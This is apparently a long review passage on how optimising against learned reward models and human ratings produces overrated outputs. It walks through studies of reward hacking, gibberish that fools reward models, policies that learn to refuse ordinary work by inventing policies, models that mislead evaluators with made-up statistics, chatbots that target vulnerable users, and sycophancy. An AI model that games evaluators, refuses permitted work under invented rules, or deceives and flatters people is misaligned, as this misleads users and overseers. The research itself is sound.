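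The advantage of manipulation also varies by task. Flattery doesn't help a mathematical proof that a computer checks line by line. A ceiling on ratings can also let honest plans tie with manipulative ones. Suppose the highest possible score in the toy case is 5. In every 10,000 plans, about two ordinary ones and one manipulative one reach that score. A search that broke ties at random would choose a manipulative plan at most about a third of the time, however many plans it compared. That is still a high risk, but without the ceiling it would approach certainty as the search compared more plans.

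### When changing the person pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of the incentive to change someone. It represents a person by a "cognitive state", θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates things. An AI system's action can change this state along with the rest of the world, so the person may rate the action differently afterwards than he would have before it changed him.

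In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at +100. If doing nothing counts as zero, a system that shows him conspiracy theories at each of *H* steps, and adds up his ratings as he gives them, collects

−100 + 100(*H* − 1).

The total is −100 over one step, 0 over two, 100 over three, and 800 over ten. So a system that looks more than two steps ahead gets a higher total by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, although he would have objected at the start.

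They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible states, actions have predictable effects and the person can't return to the original state. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any available without it, then over a long enough period the system will always do better by changing the person. Looking only one step ahead doesn't remove every such incentive. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later reduces the reader's trust in the site, so a system that looks only one step ahead has more reason to use it than one that plans further ahead.

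If an approval model were trained on Bob's original ratings, before he saw any conspiracy theories, and never updated, it would keep scoring them at −100, and the best policy would be to do nothing. In this example, freezing the model in advance removes the incentive to change Bob.

Holding the model fixed at the person's original ratings causes other problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his ratings, the policy that scores best is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he ever has doubts. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step. A system that maximises his original ratings will push him into poetry and keep him there against his later wishes.

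Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method of training chatbots on human comparisons to a third rule, which uses only the person's ratings at the end. Raters compare answers after reading them, when any effect of the answers on the rater has already happened. Under this rule, converting Bob raises a plan's score even over a single step, because only the converted Bob gives a rating. The comparison rests on simplifying assumptions, and it fits the brief effect of a persuasive answer on a labeller much better than a slow change in someone's character, which a few minutes of labelling could hardly cause.

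These examples prove that such incentives can exist, but their numbers are assumed, so they can't show how easily a real system could change a real person.

### Why more ratings may not help

Engineers can often correct a model's error by asking people about the plans it misjudged. This does not work when a plan has successfully manipulated the person they ask, because that person will confirm the high score, as the estate agent's client would for the damp house.

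Retraining has the same weakness when a plan has changed the person. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once converted, may tell the system that he wants to stay as he is.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, extends this worry to cases where nobody lies. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to think that human values are exempt. People formed their values in a small range of situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to arbitrary. An AI system that sincerely tried to find out what people most want could therefore end up searching for adversarial examples to the people themselves. It might offer them irresistible new entertainment, or a moral argument that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

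If a person's values are the standard, it is unclear how those values could give a wrong answer. Dai replies that some values are more arbitrary than others, contrasting those that have a deep justification with those that exist because a cosmic ray once struck somebody's brain. Defining real value as an endorsed rating runs into the same problem. If two honest and complete explanations would lead the person to endorse different ratings, the definition doesn't settle which rating is right.

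A more practical objection is that people can notice when they may be judging badly. Someone who finds an argument intuitively very appealing can still check the steps, ask a friend or wait a week. Explicit reasoning has also served people well in circumstances very different from those they evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to one it gets right. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but he thinks they can also fail together, and he cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human manipulators have caused this. Those cases show that people can go badly wrong under pressure from other people, but they are weaker evidence that a piece of text could mislead a careful rater that badly in a few minutes.

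More ratings teach the error only if they come from someone the plan has influenced. A colleague who hasn't read the sales pitch may give a better rating, as may the same person after a surveyor's visit. Armstrong anticipates this remedy. He argues that if the search has to satisfy a summary, then an automated check and finally a human inspector, it will favour worlds that get past all three. His objection is strongest when every check feeds into the search. If the surveyor inspects only the house the search has already chosen, and his verdicts never go back into the scores, he can still miss the damp, but the search can't select houses for his particular blind spots.

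### Manipulation without intent

In the toy case, a manipulative plan can be chosen without any intent to manipulate, though the word "manipulative" suggests intent. A best-of-*n* sampler has no aims and would pick the plan only because it scores highest.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, discussed a related case with Dai in an exchange about how to design rewards. Suppose the owner of a computer network rewards an AI system whenever nobody appears to have broken in. Some protective actions work for reasons she can't follow. She loses much of what the system could do for her if she refuses to reward these actions, but if she rewards them for their apparent results, she also rewards any action that hides a break-in.

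Dai pointed out that a person can fall into this trap without any AI. The owner might try many security measures and rely on an imperfect alarm to learn which ones work. If one of them happens to stop the alarm from detecting intruders, it will go off less often and she will do more of the same, deceiving herself without meaning to.

Training can teach an AI system to exploit a flaw in its overseer's evaluation even if the system never plans to. Dai raises this possibility as an objection to the hope that an overseer could read a system's reasoning and catch it planning an attack. The system may be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger the flaw. Training then reinforces that line of thought because it earned a high reward, and an overseer looking for a plan to attack would find nothing.

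Another participant in the discussion answered that training changes a system in many small steps. An overseer could compare successive versions, find the first in which something had gone wrong and retrain from the version before it. This would fail if an easy route to fooling the overseer looked acceptable at every step. Dai replied that even a crude training process might eventually find every available flaw given enough computing power.

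Some definitions of manipulation exclude unintended influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat intent as one of four features that a definition might include, along with incentives, covertness and harm. They count a system as having intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Leaving intent out of the definition risks including a system that takes a manipulative action once while trying things at random, but requiring it makes the definition depend on a property that researchers don't yet agree how to measure.

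The argument about approval models doesn't require the planner to intend to mislead, because a misleading plan harms the person just as much if it was selected by chance. Intent does affect how fast the danger grows, since a planner that models the rater can construct misleading plans instead of waiting to sample one.

### Won't the model learn that people dislike manipulation?

People dislike finding out that someone has manipulated them, and their ratings reflect this. An approval model trained on enough of these ratings should give a low score to a plan that openly includes blackmailing or drugging the rater. This is a serious objection to the assumption that manipulative plans outscore honest ones.

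Suppose that in the toy case, 99 out of every 100 manipulative plans are blatant and the model scores them very low. The rest make up one plan in a million, so a search over 10,000 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one, instead of 63%. Even with the 60,000 samples that Gao's team drew, the chance is only about 6%. For moderate search, then, ordinary disapproval may provide most of the protection needed.

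Penalising plans that raters recognise as manipulative doesn't affect the manipulative plans they miss, and a stronger search will find those. The same problem arises in training a system to write plans. Rewarding whatever sounds effective, however unpleasant, produces plans that nobody would want to carry out, but rewarding only the plans that readers find acceptable favours both acceptable plans and plans that hide what makes them unacceptable.

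Alternatively, the highest-scoring input could be meaningless text that manipulates nobody. The three premises give reasons to expect manipulative plans among the overrated ones, but other kinds of error may well produce higher scores. A person who reads the winning plan before approving it will reject gibberish at once. A manipulative plan is more likely to pass this review, because it appeals to the person as well as getting a high score from the model. Human review could therefore reduce the number of overrated plans that people carry out, while increasing the proportion of those plans that are manipulative.

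### Where persuasion ends

People often don't recognize manipulation, and neither do those who write definitions of it, so the objection that people disapprove of manipulation assumes too much. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane and tells her about recent crashes. Everything he says is true, yet he may well be manipulating her. Graphic pictures of the damage done by smoking appeal to emotion and may tell smokers nothing new, but few people would call them manipulative. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations through inertia, and many people welcome the result.

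Awareness separates some of these cases. In Carroll and colleagues' account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation requires that the person be unaware of something, but it is hard to specify what. For example, hardly any users of a recommendation algorithm know how it chooses what to show them, though most know that it is there.

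A stricter rule would treat all intentional influence as manipulation. It would rule out a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, because the program's whole purpose is to change what the pupil believes. Under another proposed test, a plan is manipulative if reading it would make a person more favourable to the system's later plans. An honest explanation that cleared up a misunderstanding would fail this test.

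Carroll, Foote and colleagues show why better mathematics won't settle the matter. If Bob's conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and then loves for the rest of her life, many people would want the system to go ahead. Yet the ratings can be identical in both cases, so the difference has to come from a judgement about which changes are good for a person.

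They compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings should count. Besides current, original and final ratings, they consider five others:

| Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Use the ratings the person would have come to give if the system had done nothing | It gives up on helping people improve beyond their natural course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Use current ratings, but forbid any effect on how the person develops | It may allow little except doing nothing |
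| Use only the immediate rating | It still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Use the ratings of one state that somebody judges to be the right one | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push the person away from that state |
| Act only if every state the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

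The last rule comes closest to avoiding a judgement about legitimate influence. It would stop the system from converting Bob, since his original self objects. It would also forbid the piano lessons, because the child who hates them is one of the selves with a veto. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build systems that do very little or make contested decisions about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

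The training data for an approval model has to reflect decisions about which changes to a person are objectionable. If labellers mark down every plan that would change someone's mind, the model will reject good teaching. If they mark down only the changes they find objectionable, it will learn their judgment, including any mistakes that a persuasive plan could exploit.

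## What happens when reward models are optimised hard?

To check whether a strong search finds overrated answers, researchers need to compare the reward model's score for each answer with the answer's true quality. People could judge the quality, but measuring small changes in it takes a great many judgements, and every increase in the strength of the search requires more. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with another reward model in 2022.

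In their design, a large reward model called the gold evaluator stands in for the human raters. It labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train smaller reward models on those labels. They then search for answers that a smaller model scores highly and score those answers with the gold evaluator. If the smaller model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the search is overoptimising the smaller model.

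The gold evaluator had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The smaller reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, trained on 90,000 and kept the rest for testing. They labelled as better whichever answer the gold evaluator scored higher, so the labels had none of the noise that human raters add. In most of the experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the answers.

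One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold evaluator gave it 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the small model scored a description of a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but the gold evaluator gave it −0.34.

Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts is smooth. The gold score rises and then falls, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. As Gao and colleagues point out, independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this fall, so their reward models must have had errors of another kind.

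### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measure the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base distribution. They set the average gold score at the start to zero. The gold score *R* then closely follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes how much the search gains at first and β how quickly the gains run out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

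The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This gives *d* = α/(2β) and a gold score of α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in graphs, so the round numbers here are illustrative. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1, where *d* = 2, or 4 nats. A sampler reaches 4 nats with about 150 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers the gold score falls to 0.66, and with about 24 million it returns to zero. On this curve, best-of-*n* can waste a lot of computing power, but it would be hard to make it produce answers worse than the ones it started with.

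For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*. It is zero at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at β*d*. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at *d* = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.8. The score returns to zero at *e* times the peak's distance, here *d* = 12.2, or about 148 nats.

A policy can cover that distance quite easily. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run peaked after 1,000 steps, the formula would put it back where it started after about 2,700. (Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.)

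KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods, which look more alike at the same reward-model score. In that comparison, reinforcement learning has a larger gap between the two scores at first but reaches a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues link α and β to varieties of Goodhart's law. The reward model's own score grows roughly linearly with *d*. They attribute the difference between that slope and α to regressional errors (selection for noise), and they attribute β mostly to extremal errors (answers unlike the training data). This interpretation is plausible, but a good fit with two constants can't establish which mechanism produced the curve.

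### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. The constants changed smoothly with size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller β. Small changes in β matter a good deal. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.36 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the gold score at the peak from 1.8 to 2.1.

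More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Larger reward models generally learned faster past that threshold, but they needed nearly as many comparisons to reach it.

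Gao and colleagues couldn't find as neat a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold evaluator has 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they tried best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

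That is very slow growth. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) from about 2.5 to about 3.6. For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A set of *M* comparisons includes at most 2*M* answers and carries no information about the rest, so the most anyone can do is pick the best answer it includes. The best of *m* normal draws averages at most √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean, so each further improvement takes many times more data. They infer that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of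 the number of comparisons.

Real reward models can do better than this model allows in one respect, because they generalise to answers that nobody compared. The theorem also limits the gain but doesn't explain the fall that follows, because its reward model is an ideal Bayesian estimate, and searching harder against such an estimate does no harm on average.

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable policy exploits a reward model more quickly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it wrote better answers to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between the two scores. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result next to other work in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards.

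Developers can also stop from time to time, collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Suppose that they split a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, and that the same constants apply in each. A round contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)), and *k* of them add up to

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

The extra rounds therefore add β*d* log *k* to the gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each new round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it, and they note that it must fail when *k* is large. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining on human feedback.

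Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey describes a similar decline in these methods when the policy moves far from its starting point. The policy then seems to make the same sort of mistake a reward model would have made, since it learned from the same limited data.

### Does quality always rise and then fall?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the shape of the curve for methods such as best-of-*n*, which search each time a user asks a question. The paper ranks all answers by the reward model's score, gives each a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, and treats true quality as a function of *u*.

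In their example, true quality is proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*). It is highest at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top, where the reward model is badly wrong. If we scale the highest quality to 1, the average true quality of the best of *n* answers is

*n* / (*C*(*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)), with *C* ≈ 0.0294.

| Answers compared | Average percentile of the winner | Average true quality |
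|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 92.3 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 99.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

The peak is at the square root of 12 × 13, or about 12.5 answers. By 156 answers, the sampler does no better than picking at random. The reward model's scores are wrong only for answers near the top, but nearly all the winners of a larger search come from there.

Khalaf and colleagues state a general theorem that, as *n* grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

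They state the theorem for any bounded true quality, which is too broad, but it holds if quality has a single peak as a function of the score. Suppose instead that an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or between the 99.99th and 99.999th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.09 for one answer, 0.71 for the highest-scoring of 25, 0.09 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 and 0.70 for the highest-scoring of 25,000. So a developer who has seen quality rise and then fall can't be sure that it won't rise again and, more worryingly, one who has seen it level off can't be sure that it won't fall later.

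Their experiments used a gold evaluator trained on human preferences and small reward models of 44 million parameters. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimisation occurred even with perfectly consistent labels, but it was more pronounced when they randomly reversed a quarter of the labels, and more visible with less training data. In some runs, quality fell from the first increase in *n*. In others, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium searches, then rose suddenly in large ones. The smooth rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' graphs is therefore common but not universal.

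### Meaningless text with excellent scores

Best-of-*n* sampling and ordinary training start from fluent answers and mostly stay near them. A search that isn't limited to fluent text can find much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested an open reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. They optimised two kinds of meaningless text to get high scores from the model, then compared them with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

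| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | n/a |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimised text, first kind | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimised text, second kind | 43.8 | 100% |

The optimised text consisted of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and several languages. When GPT-5 was asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, its story scored 30.6, while a string containing no story scored 43.8. A second reward model of similar size, built on a different language model, gave the meaningless text average scores of 16.9 and 14.8, and GPT-5's answers an average of 8.1.

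The low scores for random text show that the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar, and that it correctly gives nearly all nonsense a low score. The overrated strings are so rare that random sampling would be unlikely to find one. Before optimisation, the system that later averaged 43.8 averaged about −18, and only about 1% of its outputs beat GPT-5's answers.

This makes Kwa and colleagues' work on the tails of reward-model errors less reassuring. They tested older models, so the results don't contradict each other, but well-behaved scores on random samples are evidently a poor guide to what a search that learns from its own successes can reach.

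Ranking first on a benchmark did not protect the reward model either, because a benchmark tests answers chosen in advance rather than those a search will select.

### Judges that write out their verdicts

Many evaluators are now language models, called judges, that grade answers in words. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers a related design, the generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, sometimes with reasons, instead of producing only a number. One might hope that writing out reasons would make an evaluator harder to fool.

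Very simple tricks can still raise scores. Zhang and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 in which adding a short phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, led judges to give high scores regardless of answer quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a system that revised itself in response to a judge's verdicts. One revision added nothing of substance but matched the judge's phrasing, and the measured pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

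In the same work, a judge tuned to agree with people matched human labels 80% of the time on the small sample used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of cases. Choosing the judge's instructions by their result on a small sample is itself a search, and it can select instructions that look better than they are.

A weakness that researchers find by hand may never come up in training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes weaknesses that other researchers had published and examines which of them a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge. Developers could use such results to screen judges before training.

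The most instructive experiment on judges is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which followed Gao and colleagues' design and used a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI as the gold evaluator. Some of the smaller judges immediately gave a score from 0 to 9, while others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out a chain of thought.

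Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold evaluator fell. With larger judges, the gold evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they eventually fell with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The outcome looked much better with reasoning judges. The gold evaluator's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

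Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers. In the case they describe in detail, the policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then invented a policy banning exactly that request and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. The gold evaluator gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

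The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems. The policy was trained from an open model with only 8 billion parameters. Policies trained from two other small models scored lower, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

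The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers would not have predicted any of this. The table gives their agreement with the gold evaluator, where 100 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold evaluator | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| The same, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold evaluator's examples | 86.0 | Falls |
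| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold evaluator's examples | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold evaluator's examples | 89.3 | Rises |

Two of these judges have almost the same agreement (86.0 and 85.9) but led to opposite results. The gold score kept rising only with judges that had learned to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning. These judges may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, in which case a policy that learned to fool the judge would also fool the gold evaluator.

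### What a gold evaluator cannot measure

These experiments show that search finds inputs that learned evaluators overrate. This holds for reward models and judges of many sizes, whether the search is done by sampling or by training. The experiments are weaker evidence about manipulation of people, partly because the gold evaluator takes the place of human judges.

Gao and colleagues treat the gold evaluator's score as the truth, so judgement error, the part that comes from people's own mistaken ratings, is zero by definition. They name this as the main limitation of their work, because human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If the gold evaluator rated plans as people do, a plan that deceived people perfectly would show no overoptimisation in such a test.

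The gold evaluator also makes mistakes that few people would make. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole that lets water through and damages the road. The gold evaluator gave it 0.55, slightly more than the sponge, so a graph of gold scores would show this as an improvement.

Errors like these can bias the results in either direction. If the gold evaluator and the reward model share a mistake, the experiment doesn't detect it and the search looks safer than it is, as happened with the invented policies. If the gold evaluator scores good but unusual answers too low, the experiment shows a decline that people would not have noticed. Similar training data and underlying language models make shared mistakes likely, and Gao and colleagues worried that reward models might be too closely correlated for their results to carry over to real raters.

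The tasks are also much smaller than those in the argument about manipulative plans. Each policy writes a single answer, often no longer than a page or two, and an evaluator scores it immediately. The policy doesn't have months to change what somebody believes or enjoys, and doesn't have to predict how a particular person will react. We therefore can't learn from these experiments how often manipulative plans occur among long plans, or whether they would outscore the best honest ones.

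Most of the overrated answers that the searches found would not manipulate anyone. A person who asked for a story would reject a page of code fragments, and one who asked for an essay would be annoyed by a refusal. The answers that invent policies come closest to manipulation, because they gain approval through false claims about the rules and about themselves. Those claims work on an evaluator that treats them as evidence, but a user who only wanted an essay has little reason to be impressed.

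Reward models can also favour flaws that might well deceive a person. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, many of them on legal questions. One answer in each pair was sound, while the other had roughly the same length and style but contained a specific flaw, such as a false claim to authority, excessive agreement with the user or the removal of necessary caveats. The models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. When the flaw was the removal of caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters preferred the sound answer in only 21% of pairs.

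Giving confident advice without its caveats is a familiar way to mislead a client, who may never notice they are missing. But people designed the flaws in this test, and for the legal questions they had a language model write them into sound answers. The test shows that some reward models would reward such an answer if a search produced it, but it does not show how often a search would produce one.

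## Has training on human approval produced manipulation?

A gold evaluator can't show whether an answer would mislead a person. To find out, researchers have to show the results of a search to people, or at least to language models that simulate users. Several groups have done so since 2024, and their findings bear on three possible effects. Training on approval could produce a system that deceives raters about its answers, earns high ratings by flattering them, or lastingly changes what they believe, want or depend on. The evidence is strongest for deception, because a controlled experiment measured it with human raters, and weakest for lasting change.

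A system can have any of these effects without intending to. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines deception as manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs, whether or not the system intends it. The paper reserves "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but deceives selectively, when rewards or instructions favour deception.

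### Deceiving the rater

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* compares how well people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right, or ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they earned more when they were correct.

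The researchers did not design the training rewards to encourage deception. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

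After training, evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more answers, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | After | Evaluators' error rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
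| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two options ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

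The trained question-answering model invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative and quoted the parts of the passage that seemed to support its answer. Its arguments were also more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

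These are judgement errors, which experiments with a gold evaluator exclude by design. The question-answering model's arguments persuaded evaluators who hadn't supplied the training data, so it had learned more than the quirks of one reward model.

The conditions favoured deception. Evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read 5,000 tokens carefully, and with a few hours they would presumably have caught many of the invented statistics. The models were small. Only ten students judged the programs, and the rise in individual evaluators' error rates on that task was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who can't check them fully, but it doesn't show how well the same tricks would work on experts with enough time.

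### Training on simulated users

Evaluators in that experiment only had to say whether an answer was correct. People who use a chatbot for advice or errands also give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can train on those ratings cheaply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training might teach. They used language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies, because using real people would have raised ethical and practical problems.

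The chatbot was an open model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round it talked to simulated users, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Williams and colleagues repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

| Setting | What the user does | What the chatbot learned |
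|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a temptation, such as drug use or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

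The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. That surprised the researchers, because the chatbot could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and its earlier safety training discouraged the behaviour that users rewarded.

Most people in a therapy conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. When the researchers showed it two conversations that differed only in the description of the user's character, it encouraged the user described as gullible and warned the one described as independent. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

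So few users are enough because a chatbot that can identify them can treat them differently. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice at +1 and encouragement at −1, while the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can give each what it rewards and average 1. Training favours this even though it raises the average by only 0.04, which a developer watching the average might never notice.

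Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The trained chatbots scored about the same as the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total in some runs. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful, but its scores on the public tests improved, so a developer could have mistaken it for a safer system. Second, they had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the filter removed lies about successful bookings but left in subtler replies, and the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning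 bad weather in New York. Users might never suspect such a remark, whereas they would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist.

The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. It removed most of the clearly harmful replies and left borderline ones. The chatbot still learned to produce clearly harmful replies, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline ones.

### Flattering the rater

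OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

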